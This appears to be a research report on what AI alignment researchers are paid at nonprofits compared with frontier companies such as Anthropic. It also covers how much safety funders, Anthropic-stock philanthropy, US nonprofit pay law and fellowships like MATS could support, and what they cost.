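Some nonprofits now match these salaries. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, advertises researcher salaries of up to about $503,000. It says it is open to paying "much higher" for very experienced and exceptional people (METR, 2026). Redwood Research, which studies the risk that AI systems will pursue goals their developers didn't intend, offers up to $850,000, according to a careers charity's listing.

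 Both of its research jobs in that listing have the same range, which starts at $350,000.

FAR.AI, another Berkeley nonprofit, pays much less. Its *Research Engineer* offers $100,000 to $190,000, its *Senior Research Engineer* offers $150,000 to $250,000, and Jobera's *far.ai* lists a research lead post at up to $270,000. Timaeus, which applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment, pays even less. Its *Research Scientist and Research Engineer Roles* offered contractors $50 to $100 an hour, based on salaries of $80,000 to $160,000 plus a premium of about 30 percent. By contrast, Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, offers up to $500,000 in its *Research Scientist/Research Engineer*.

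Two British employers pay in the lower half of the range. Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* listing offers £100,000 to £200,000. Some Apollo listings also mention equity, which an ordinary nonprofit can't grant, so its salaries are an imperfect guide to nonprofit pay. The government's AI Security Institute offers £65,000 to £145,000 in its *Control Red Team* listing. The top figure combines a base salary of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The institute also pays 28.97 percent of base salary into a pension, about £21,600 a year at that level.

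University pay is harder to estimate because few academic job ads are specifically for alignment. As a rough guide, a research engineering post at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, paid £45,505 to £51,241 on a 12-month contract. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of $50,000 for a postdoc. Established professors can earn several times as much.

The table converts pounds at $1.35, the rate in Apollo's ad.

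| Employer and role | Advertised salary | Stock | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours listing for Redwood Research, researcher | $350,000–$850,000 | None mentioned | 2026 |
| METR, technical staff | $286,000–$503,000 | None | March 2026 |
| Transluce, researcher | $250,000–$500,000 | None mentioned | Undated |
| Jobera listing for FAR.AI, research lead | $170,000–$270,000 | None | May 2026 |
| Apollo Research, evaluations researcher | $135,000–$270,000 | In some listings | Undated |
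| AI Security Institute, control researcher | $88,000–$196,000 | None | September 2026 |
| Timaeus, researcher (salary band) | $80,000–$160,000 | None mentioned | January 2026 |
| Alan Turing Institute, research engineer | $61,000–$69,000 | None | Undated |

Nonprofit pay for alignment researchers varies widely. Redwood's range for an IT systems administrator starts at $250,000, the top of FAR.AI's range for a senior research engineer. A funder would need $8.5 million a year to pay ten researchers at the top of Redwood's researcher pay range and $2.7 million at the top of FAR.AI's, before taxes, benefits and compute.

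### Pay in nonprofit tax filings

Tax filings show what nonprofits actually paid. Most US charities file a yearly Form 990, on which they declare the pay of their officers, directors and key employees, along with that of their best-paid other staff above $100,000. In 2023, declared pay at AI safety and effective altruism organisations was most often around $178,000. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has supplied much of the alignment field's money and staff.)

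This average is not the salary of a typical alignment researcher. The forms omit many people who earn less than $100,000, which makes pay look higher than it is. They also cover executives and operations staff, and some of the organisations do no technical research. A few very large salaries pull the average above the most common salary.

Organisations of similar size, such as Redwood and FAR.AI, declared quite different pay for equivalent roles. The difference was still present in the 2026 job ads. It may come from how much money each organisation has raised, or from different ideas about what pay is fair.

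The 2023 filings predate Meta's campaign, so they can't show its effect on nonprofit pay. METR's job ads are more useful. METR once advertised senior research jobs at $276,000 to $420,000. Its advertised maximum was about $451,000 in a later ad and $503,000 in March 2026, which is 20 percent above $420,000. OpenAI's maximum for alignment work also rose 20 percent, from $370,000 in an older ad to $445,000. Nonprofit salaries seem to have followed company salaries, but neither has risen on anything like the scale of Meta's offers.

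### The gap for a senior researcher

Suppose a senior alignment researcher has offers from Anthropic and METR, each at the top of the advertised range. The pay they would give up by choosing METR is:

pay given up = company salary + yearly value of company stock − nonprofit salary

Excluding stock, METR pays about $3,000 a year more than Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its stock grants to alignment researchers, but its stock pay in the third quarter of 2026 averaged roughly $830,000 per employee on an annualized basis. If the researcher received that average, the Anthropic offer would be worth about $1.33 million a year, and the researcher would give up about $827,000 a year by joining METR.

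| Alternative to Anthropic | Top advertised salary | Pay given up, without stock | Pay given up, with stock | Share of Anthropic pay given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $850,000 | None (gains $350,000) | $480,000 | 36% |
| METR | $503,000 | None (gains $3,000) | $827,000 | 62% |
| FAR.AI, research lead | $270,000 | $230,000 | $1.06 million | 80% |
| AI Security Institute | $196,000 | $304,000 | $1.13 million | 85% |

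A senior researcher's stock grant could be well above the company average. If it were worth $2 million a year, the researcher would give up about $2 million a year by joining METR, or 80 percent of their total pay.

The gap is wider for someone who already works at Anthropic and holds stock that has risen in value. A researcher who held the average of about $16 million in restricted stock units, vesting evenly over four years, would give up about $4 million a year by leaving for METR. Most employees probably hold less, but unvested stock may still make it much cheaper for a nonprofit to recruit people before they join a company than afterwards.

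Even the smallest of these sacrifices is larger than the quarter of their pay that biologists gave up in Scott Stern's study. At the same discount, someone with a $1.33 million offer would want about $1 million from a nonprofit, which is more than any of these employers advertises. Nonprofits still employ alignment researchers, so some of them must value the work far more than Stern's biologists valued publishing, or they never had an offer like Anthropic's.

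### Whether pay limits hiring

METR has shown signs of difficulty finding staff. In an older hiring notice, it called researchers and engineers with substantial machine learning experience "the main bottleneck" for one set of tests. Its bonus for referring a successful candidate rose from $5,000 in an early scheme to $21,000 by the time of *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*. METR also wants to run many more evaluations than it has in the past, according to its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*.

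METR has also changed how it describes its pay. In 2023 it compared its pay with Bay Area technology jobs, excluding equity. Its *Careers* page now describes base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". An employer with plenty of suitable applicants would have less reason to offer salaries at that level.

A referral bonus, however, helps an employer find candidates rather than persuade them to accept an offer. If METR's main problem were rejected offers, it would do better to spend the money on salaries. The bonus suggests that METR doesn't know of enough people with the right skills, and higher pay would help with that only by drawing in people who hadn't considered applying.

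Other employers' job ads have also stayed up for a long time. Apollo Research's ad for a *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* was still on a job board more than six months after Apollo posted it, and Transluce's ad for a *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* was still on one after 17 months. This is weak evidence of a shortage, since a growing organisation may hire several people through the same ad, and job boards don't always remove old ads.

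The AI Security Institute is a useful comparison because it pays so much less. Its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* at one point listed no open technical research jobs, so the institute had either filled its posts or run out of budget for new ones. The same page describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director, but it doesn't explain why they left, so their departures are not evidence that low pay drove people out.

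Researchers have moved in both directions between companies and other employers. Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the institute. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Evan Hubinger went the other way, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Anthropic. Irving's and Christiano's moves show that some senior people will leave a frontier company for a job without stock, but it is unclear how many would, because well-known researchers are the easiest to track and may have unusual motives or savings.

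The share of alignment researchers who work at companies is also uncertain. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Any such count depends on who qualifies. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests could be classed as either a safety researcher or a product developer.

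Ads and job boards suggest that nonprofits struggle to find experienced people, but not that the pay gap is the main cause. The best evidence on that would be a record of the candidates who declined nonprofit offers, with their reasons and the jobs they took instead.

### Compute, model access and colleagues

Someone who chooses Anthropic over METR may want more than the stock, because frontier companies let alignment researchers change the models people use. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* role includes putting successful techniques into the company's training and deployment. A nonprofit researcher who invents a better training method has to persuade a company to adopt it.

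Outside employers have their own attractions. Apollo works with several companies and tells candidates that this gives them access to a wider range of models than they would have at any one company. The AI Security Institute offers ample compute, access to models before their release and freedom from product pressure. Its control team tests the monitoring systems that companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use to catch misbehaving AI agents. A researcher who wants to compare companies or check their claims could do so more easily at the institute than at a company.

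According to *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, METR has begun to place its own researchers inside frontier companies, where they investigate incidents and test how well the companies monitor their AI agents. If more companies allow this, nonprofits will be able to offer some inside access, one of the main things that only company jobs used to provide.

Some people refuse to work at a frontier company at any salary because they think safety research there helps the company build more powerful models or makes it look more responsible than it is. A nonprofit can hire them for far less than Anthropic would pay. Others think alignment research can make a difference only at the frontier companies.

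These preferences make it hard to tell how much pay matters. If a researcher leaves a nonprofit for Anthropic and gets a higher salary, stock, more compute and new colleagues, we can't tell from the move which of these persuaded them to leave. A funder that responded by raising salaries might do less good than one that spent the same money on compute.

### The dispute over high nonprofit salaries

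People in effective altruism were arguing about nonprofit salaries before Meta's campaign, and critics worried about those above $150,000. That figure is just over half of METR's current minimum salary for researchers.

Like Amodei, the critics fear that high pay attracts people who care less about the mission. Most safety nonprofits are small, so each employee makes decisions that managers can't fully check. A researcher who cares more about interesting problems than useful ones may choose the wrong project, and a less committed manager may hire others like themselves. Interviewers can screen out people who don't care at all, but may struggle to tell a fairly committed candidate from a very committed one. Some critics therefore suggested limiting salaries to about 80 percent of what a person could earn elsewhere, with a lower percentage for people who could earn a great deal.

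High pay could discourage the most committed applicants. If a salary attracts many strong candidates, someone who wants to make a difference may conclude that a capable person will take the job anyway, and look instead for a position that would otherwise stay empty.

Defenders of higher pay reply that commitment and willingness to accept low pay are different things. A dedicated researcher may have children, a partner who can't work or parents to support, and people from the wider charity world may accept modest salaries without caring much about AI risk. Psychological research led by Lucius Caviola found a correlation of only about 0.24 between willingness to give to others, including distant strangers, and preference for the most effective ways of helping, which is some evidence that generous people don't always have good judgment about priorities. But the correlation is hard to interpret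 because Caviola's team chose the survey questions partly for how well the answers predicted interest in effective altruism. None of the questions measured the salary a person would accept.

What applicants could earn elsewhere complicates the critics' argument. Suppose a nonprofit offers $300,000 and attracts two applicants, one who could earn $250,000 elsewhere and one who could earn $1.33 million. The first may only want a raise, but the second would give up about $1 million a year and must have a strong reason. At $150,000, the nonprofit might have attracted neither. The higher salary therefore attracts some people with weak motives, but also some who are both very able and very committed, and the result depends on whether the employer can identify the able ones.

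A field experiment in Zambia supports this reasoning. In "Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?", Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera, Edward Davenport and Scott Lee studied a national recruitment drive for a new health care job. Advertising the job's career benefits attracted applicants who were on average less motivated to help others, but the additional applicants at the top of the ability range were just as motivated as the others. The recruits drawn by these benefits also did better work, and child malnutrition in the areas they served fell by 25 percent.

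The experiment tested career prospects instead of salary, and health workers' results are easier to measure than alignment researchers'. If Yudkowsky is right that funders can't tell good alignment work from bad, they may also be unable to identify the best applicants, which would make the critics' fear more serious. Some employers try to reduce this problem by watching candidates work. FAR.AI, for example, asks research engineering applicants to complete a paid trial of one to two weeks.

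High pay is least likely to attract the wrong people when they could earn much more elsewhere. A researcher who turns down $1.33 million from Anthropic for $503,000 at METR gives up a lot of money, even if METR's salary is generous by the standards of ordinary charities. FAR.AI's *Head of Engineering Research* says that other organisations would better suit candidates who want equity or who value pay above everything else. The critics' case is stronger for jobs where companies wouldn't pay much more, including many in operations. For example, an IT administrator who earns $250,000 at Redwood may not be giving up any pay.

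## What safety funders can afford

Safety funders can support several hundred alignment researchers or more at the salaries nonprofits now pay, but only a few at Meta's prices. Funders may soon have much more to spend, because charities and people who have promised to donate hold Anthropic and OpenAI stock worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But the holders intend most of this wealth for other purposes, and money is only one of the limits on hiring.

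### Current spending

The largest safety funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025) wrote that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had made $40 million in grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. Mendel was one of three people on the team who investigated grants. A later advertisement for trainees, MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, gives the 2025 total as above $150 million.

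Coefficient Giving's wider AI safety spending also covers security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and training them). According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, this spending totaled $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving expects it to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed about as much as in all of 2025.

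| Yearly pay per researcher | Researchers for $140 million (technical team, 2025) | Researchers for $1 billion (all AI safety grants, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1, with $40 million left over | 10 |
| $10 million | 14 | 100 |
| $1 million | 140 | 1,000 |
| $300,000 | 467 | 3,333 |

These counts leave out compute and overheads, which matter most when salaries are low. If each researcher needed another $200,000 a year for compute, payroll taxes and office space, $140 million would support 280 people with salaries of $300,000 instead of 467. For someone paid $100 million, the same $200,000 would make almost no difference.

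Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. If all of it went on salaries, $35 million a year would pay 100 researchers at the bottom of Redwood's advertised range or 41 at the top. Coefficient Giving also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It approved an initial $10 million, about five weeks' pay for one person earning $100 million a year, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

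Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger budgets, including money for "higher salaries to compete for top talent". Nonprofit pay is therefore rising partly because a funder has chosen to support higher salaries.

Smaller funders are growing too. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of public information and estimates, lists ten other sources of grants. Its figures add up to roughly $550 million for the whole field in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals are rough because they count some money twice, when one funder gives to another, and because the $350 million expected from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is double its figure for the first half of the year. The totals also include money for policy and other non-alignment work.

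### Wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI

The stock that might pay for future grants is worth far more than these budgets.

| Holder | Approximate value | Intended use | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Broad public benefit, such as helping workers affected by AI | No timetable for spending |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match | $70 billion | Charities of the employees' choice | Limits on selling, and no deadline for grants from donor-advised funds |
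| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion | Undecided | Pledges not binding, and limits on selling for up to a year |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | Disease research, AI resilience, communities and other causes | Nearly all of it is OpenAI stock or rights to stock |

The first two values are based on Anthropic's closing price of $87.64 on November 23, 2026. The founders' figure is based on the $83 offering price, and the OpenAI Foundation's is from the end of 2025.

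Anthropic created the Public Benefit Fund in October 2026 and gave it 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of the company. The board may add another 2 percent each time Anthropic's value rises by half. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts the first such increase at about $124.50 a share.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people. Its main example is support for workers who lose out from AI. Anthropic says it keeps safety research in-house because the work has commercial as well as public value, and that the fund will let it pursue its mission in new ways. This doesn't rule out grants for outside alignment research, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have had them in mind.

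About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees had pledged $23 billion of stock and would receive $53 billion in matching shares, at a share price of $95. At $87.64, the total would be about $70 billion.

Some of these employees care a great deal about AI safety, but many also support other causes. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes global health and animal welfare charities preparing for the same donations. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings influence many technology donors, calls the moment a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty.

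Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that under the company's prospectus the pledges are voluntary and revocable, with no set timing or recipients. Dario Amodei presented his pledge as a response to the economic consequences of AI, especially the concentration of wealth, so alignment may not be the founders' main cause.

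OpenAI's charity is richer still, with $167 billion in assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which shows about $41 million in grants in 2025. That is 0.025 percent of its assets, though the restructuring that created its stake in OpenAI was completed only that October. Spending has since accelerated. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), the foundation approved $1 billion in grants in eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars.

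Only part of this goes to safety. The OpenAI Foundation lists life sciences and "AI resilience" among its three initial priorities, and its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 local nonprofits that provide services, arts and journalism. The funder bulletin estimates that the foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. The foundation's resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety, so alignment researchers would get only some of the $250 million.

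### Why the money will arrive slowly

Most Anthropic shareholders are subject to a lockup, a period after a stock market listing when they can't sell their shares. It lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 days for the founders. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Even after an employee donates, a charity may wait years for the money. Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The donor gets the tax deduction when the stock goes into the account, but no law requires the account to pay anything out in a given year.

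The amounts also depend on the share price. Sataua valued the founders' pledge at nearly $80 billion in October, using the price from Anthropic's last private funding round. Three weeks later, the pledge was worth $112 billion at the offering price. The price can also fall. TechCrunch estimated on Anthropic's first day of trading that the fund, the employees' pledges and the match were worth $156 billion, and by the following Monday they were worth about $144 billion. The $12 billion drop is more than six times what the whole field expects to receive in 2026.

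Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones. A safety nonprofit that hired people on long contracts in 2026 hoping for Anthropic money would be taking a serious risk.

### The $7 billion plan

The most ambitious plan for turning such wealth into alignment research budgets $100 million a year for each of 50 exceptional people and $10 million a year for each of 200 junior people. The total of $7 billion a year is slightly more than Anthropic's entire staff of 5,300 currently costs.

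US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year. The Public Benefit Fund is a company owned by Anthropic, so the rule doesn't apply to it, but the percentage is a useful measure of what a large endowment can sustain. Five percent of $74 billion is $3.7 billion, or 53 percent of the plan's cost. Covering the full $7 billion would take an endowment of $140 billion. That is nearly as much as the fund, the employees' pledges and the match combined, so employing 250 people this way would leave donors with little for any other cause.

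The fund could instead spend its capital. At a constant share price, $74 billion would last between ten and eleven years. Donors who expect advanced AI to arrive within that time might consider this reasonable, since money left after the danger has passed would do little for alignment.

If $100 million paid for a four-year contract, the whole plan would cost $3.25 billion a year, which a 5 percent payout would cover. The junior salaries would then be the largest expense, and they are the easiest to question because $10 million a year is far more than an average Anthropic employee costs.

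The plan's author doubted that it would work well and expected its price to rise with AI companies' valuations. Another idea in the same post was to buy US residency for about a hundred foreign safety researchers at $1 million each. That would be a one-time cost of about $100 million, the same as hiring a single star for a year. It would help keep people who already do safety research, so funders wouldn't have to judge whether a celebrated model-builder would be good at it.

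### Matching ordinary senior pay

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes a cheaper plan. Funders would recruit senior researchers from frontier companies for roughly what most of them earn, which the post estimates at $500,000 to $1 million a year, and would not pursue people who could command $250 million packages. The plan would also pay for computing clusters for safety research.

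At $1 million each, 250 researchers would cost $250 million a year, or about 3.6% of the $7 billion plan. Coefficient Giving could cover that with a quarter of its expected 2026 AI safety spending, without waiting for money from Anthropic stock.

The plan's estimate of company pay is somewhat low for late 2026. A senior alignment researcher with an offer of about $1.33 million from Anthropic would have to give up a quarter of that pay, which matches the discount in Stern's study. People with ordinary idealism might accept that.

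Someone who joined Anthropic earlier would be much harder to hire. Such a researcher, with an average holding of unvested stock and a $500,000 salary, would give up roughly $4.5 million a year by leaving. The $1 million plan best suits people who are choosing their first job at a frontier company, work for a company whose stock has risen less, or are already rich enough to leave.

The essay that contains this plan argues that alignment research can't absorb billions, and it recommends spending most of the money on mass media and politics rather than hiring.

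### Grantmakers and managers

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of money it can spend well in a year. Spending money well requires people who can find good projects, judge them and persuade others to lead them, and safety funders have few such people. At the end of 2025, each of the three investigators on Mendel's team was responsible for about $47 million in grants a year.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving recruiting post from May 2026, says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money usually sits in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving has good reason to stress the job's importance when recruiting, but it did extend its deadline because too few people had applied.

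Mendel explains that these jobs are hard to fill partly because the team wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them would rather do research. Some excellent researchers also lack other skills the jobs require. Mendel was the only candidate left when the offer came. New graduates can do some of the work, but Coefficient Giving needs more experienced managers before it can take on many graduates.

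A good grantmaker can also increase the amount of money a project can use. The researcher Jason Gross once asked Mendel for $10,000 to cover one experiment's compute. After several conversations, Gross and Rajashree Agrawal received $1 million to attempt something larger. They later founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematical proofs that software is correct.

A commenter on the recruiting post questioned whether grantmakers are so scarce. The commenter, who has made grants part-time for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. That fund hires people for a month or two at a time to distribute millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money, and the commenter asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same.

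Coefficient Giving gave several reasons for the shortage in a reply. Some groups want money from other sources so that they don't depend on a single funder. Others could use more money, but not as well as competing projects, or are waiting for a review that nobody has time to do. New staff would also spend much of their time working out what is missing from the field and recruiting founders, which takes far longer than answering applications. These are good reasons, but the last one is partly a choice, because a funder willing to make less careful grants could spend more quickly.

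The $7 billion plan would need few extra grantmakers. It involves 250 hiring decisions, and Coefficient Giving made 226 public AI safety grants in 2025, worth about $400 million according to the funder bulletin. The plan would distribute more than 17 times as much money through a similar number of decisions, so each mistake would be far more expensive. One bad $100 million hire would waste enough to employ 333 people for a year at $300,000 each.

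Much therefore depends on whether funders could choose well. One critic, commenting on Mendel's post after three calls with Coefficient Giving, thought most of its grantmakers lacked a technical understanding of the hardest parts of alignment. If so, they would probably pick stars by reputation, which Yudkowsky warns against in his objection to buying genius.

New researchers also need managers. The $7 billion plan includes only 200 junior people because its author thought management capacity would run out. Each of the 50 stars could supervise four of them, but someone hired for brilliant research may be a poor manager, and supervision would take time from the work that justified the salary. Resolution instead builds an organisation around someone who has already led a research programme. The number of such people limits how fast the field can grow this way.

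### Unequal pay

A nonprofit that pays new hires much more than its existing staff is likely to cause resentment. If it raises everyone's pay to avoid this, each new hire costs much more than their salary.

Suppose nonprofits employ 500 alignment researchers at $300,000 each and want to hire 50 more from frontier companies at $1 million each. The new salaries would cost $50 million a year, and raising the original 500 to the same level would cost another $350 million. Funders would then spend an extra $400 million a year to gain 50 researchers, or $8 million per new researcher.

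The calculation overstates the problem if some of the 500 would otherwise leave for companies, because the raises would help keep them. Many also chose nonprofit work knowing they could earn more elsewhere, and might not mind a better-paid colleague who brings rare experience. Funders could put the new people in a separate organisation with its own pay scale, although salaries are hard to keep secret in a small field.

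A laboratory with a budget of $35 million a year, as Redwood would have from its new grant, would need to nearly quadruple it to make a single $100 million hire. Beyond the expense, its other researchers might reasonably ask whether the newcomer was worth more than all of them together.

### Donors with a stake in the companies

Much of the new money will come from people whose wealth depends on Anthropic's success. This matters most for nonprofits that test the company's models or check its safety claims. If such a group relied on Anthropic stock for its budget, a harsh finding that lowered the share price would also reduce its income.

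METR deals with this by refusing some donations. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it has generally been stricter in practice. METR advertises some of the highest nonprofit salaries in the field, so it is among the employers most able to use new money, but it must also be among the most careful about accepting it. Epoch AI does accept money from large AI laboratories, and FAR.AI has no published policy on donations from lab employees.

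Donors' opinions could also limit which researchers get funded. Anthropic employees mostly believe that building frontier models is compatible with safety, and critics expect them to give little to groups that want to stop the race. Transformer names PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as groups unlikely to benefit much. Researchers whose ideas fit Anthropic's view of alignment might find it much easier to get high salaries than those who think the company's whole approach is mistaken.

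Transformer is mainly funded by Coefficient Giving, which also has ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. He and Tuna have moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they won't profit personally, according to a spokesperson quoted by The New York Times. That removes a personal conflict of interest, but the nonprofit will still have more money to spend if Anthropic does well.

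These conflicts matter less for research whose results anyone can check. A proof or a published training method is equally valid whoever paid for it, but an assessment of whether a particular model is safe to release requires more trust.

### US law on nonprofit pay

American charities can legally pay high salaries if the pay is reasonable. Treasury regulations define reasonable pay as what similar organisations would ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances. The comparison can include businesses as well as charities, so a nonprofit board may use salaries at AI companies to justify the salaries it offers.

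A prudent board has members with no personal interest in the decision approve the pay, using data about comparable jobs and recording their reasons at the time. The tax authorities then presume that the pay is reasonable unless they can show otherwise. A written offer from a similar employer competing for the same person is useful evidence.

Meta's offers would be weak evidence that $100 million is a reasonable salary for an alignment researcher at a nonprofit. Meta was paying for help with commercial products, largely in stock, while the nonprofit would pay cash for research that earns it nothing. Its board would be much safer relying on what companies pay alignment researchers, though it could argue that both jobs require the same skills.

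Directors, senior executives and others with substantial influence over a charity who are paid too much must pay a tax of 25 percent of the excess, and 200 percent if they don't return the money in time. Fixed pay in a newcomer's first contract is generally exempt. An ordinary researcher may not have enough influence for the tax to apply, but a charity that pays anyone far more than their services are worth still risks its tax exemption.

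A separate excise tax applies even when the pay is reasonable. Section 4960 of the Internal Revenue Code makes a tax-exempt employer pay a 21 percent tax on an employee's compensation above $1 million a year. The tax used to cover only the employer's five highest-paid employees and people who had previously been among them. In 2025, Congress extended it to all employees for tax years beginning after December 31, 2025.

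For someone on $100 million, the tax would be:

21% × ($100 million − $1 million) = $20.8 million

A charity that paid someone $10 million a year would owe $1.89 million in tax. If charities employed all 250 people in the $7 billion plan, they would owe about $1.4 billion a year, bringing the total to $8.4 billion. They would owe nothing under the plan to match ordinary senior pay, since its salaries stop at $1 million.

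A donor could avoid the tax by employing researchers through an ordinary company. The Public Benefit Fund has this option because it is not a tax-exempt charity. A company could also offer stock, if it had a business that might become valuable. But donors have already taken a charitable deduction for money in a donor-advised fund, and they can't simply use it to pay a company's employees.

### Whether companies would outbid funders

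Companies could respond to better nonprofit offers by raising pay. For a company with 200 alignment researchers, paying each another $1 million a year to stay would cost $200 million a year, about 3 percent of what Anthropic spends on staff. Funders would then have to offer more, and each round would transfer charitable money to researchers without adding anyone to the field.

Greater donor wealth doesn't necessarily help funders hire more researchers, because a rise in Anthropic's share price increases both the donors' wealth and the pay they have to match. A 5 percent payout from the Public Benefit Fund could match the pay of about 820 people who would each give up $4.5 million a year by leaving Anthropic ($4 million in stock and $500,000 in salary). If the share price doubled, the payout would rise to $7.4 billion, but each person's stock would be worth $8 million a year, so the fund could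 match the pay of about 870 people, only 6 percent more. Donors who sold their Anthropic stock and bought other investments would be better off if the price later fell, because matching researchers' pay would cost less and the donors would still have their money.

But companies that care about equal pay, like nonprofits, can't always raise pay for alignment researchers alone, and the sums are larger. Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers partly because it wanted equally skilled people to earn the same. If 2,000 technical staff shared the pay scale of its alignment researchers, a raise of $1 million per person would cost $2 billion a year instead of $200 million.

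Higher pay at companies could also benefit alignment in the long run by giving students and researchers in other fields more reason to learn the work. This would take years, and in the meantime companies and safety funders would be competing for much the same people.

Funders risk less by bidding for individual researchers than by raising salaries across the field. If a nonprofit offers one Anthropic researcher $1 million and loses to a counteroffer, it has spent nothing, and the researcher still works on alignment. But a funder that raises salaries across the field will pay more every year for people it already had if companies raise theirs too.

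## Estimates of what creating new talent costs and how long it takes

New talent could come from training or from human enhancement. Training programmes teach alignment research to people who already have the ability for it, cost tens of thousands of dollars per person, and take months. Human enhancement would raise ability, mainly by choosing or changing the genes of people not yet born. Nobody has produced a researcher that way, and the published estimates of its cost are guesses.

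Either would add people to the field, whereas bidding against AI companies mostly moves existing researchers from one employer to another.

### What a fellowship costs

MATS, a nonprofit, runs the largest research fellowship in AI safety. It pairs newcomers for 12 weeks with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. Its director, Ryan Kidd, said in an appeal for donations towards the 2026 programmes that each additional fellow costs $40,800.

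Kidd did not itemise the $40,800. For summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute, along with housing, meals, travel and a research manager. If the $40,800 covers those terms, the stipend and compute leave only $13,800 for everything else. That is little for three months in two expensive cities, so the figure probably excludes most of the cost of staff and offices that MATS would need anyway.

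The average cost per fellow is therefore higher. The gifts listed in MATS's *Financial Transparency* add up to about $20.9 million in cash for 2025, which would be about $104,000 per fellow at 200 fellows a year. This is probably too high, because some of the money may pay for later years.

For winter 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month of compute for technical research. A fellow who used the whole compute budget would receive about $62,000 in stipend and compute over 12 weeks, up from $27,000 in summer 2026.

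None of these figures seems to include mentors' time. If a mentor from Anthropic spent two hours a week with one fellow for 12 weeks, that time would cost $15,600 at the company's average cost of $1.3 million per employee per year, or about $650 an hour. Anthropic would bear that cost, but a funder that wanted many more fellows might have to start paying for mentors.

Anthropic's own programme is longer and more expensive. Fellows work for four months and get about $15,000 a month for compute, according to Anthropic, and a weekly stipend of $3,850, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. Together, the stipend and compute come to about $127,000 per fellow. More than 35 percent of past fellows later joined Anthropic to work on safety. If the whole programme were a recruitment expense, it would cost Anthropic roughly $360,000 per hire, about a quarter of the average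 annual cost of an employee there.

### How many graduates stay in the field

Kidd reports that 80 percent of people who completed MATS before 2025 work on AI safety, and that 10 percent have founded a safety organisation or team. Such figures are based mostly on alumni who chose to answer a survey or keep an online profile.

In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 percent) answered. Of those, 49 percent had jobs or internships in alignment and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78 percent. The share among all alumni was probably lower, because people who have left a field are less likely to answer a survey about it. If none of the alumni who didn't answer worked on alignment, it would be 36 percent.

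Independent research can also mean anything from a funded project that ends in a publication to what someone does while looking for a job. One respondent had spent years applying for safety positions and was beginning to doubt it was worth continuing.

A later survey, from 2025, received 123 responses but has the same weakness. According to an analysis for MATS, the respondents are mostly engaged and successful alumni, so the results should be treated as an upper bound on the programme's effect.

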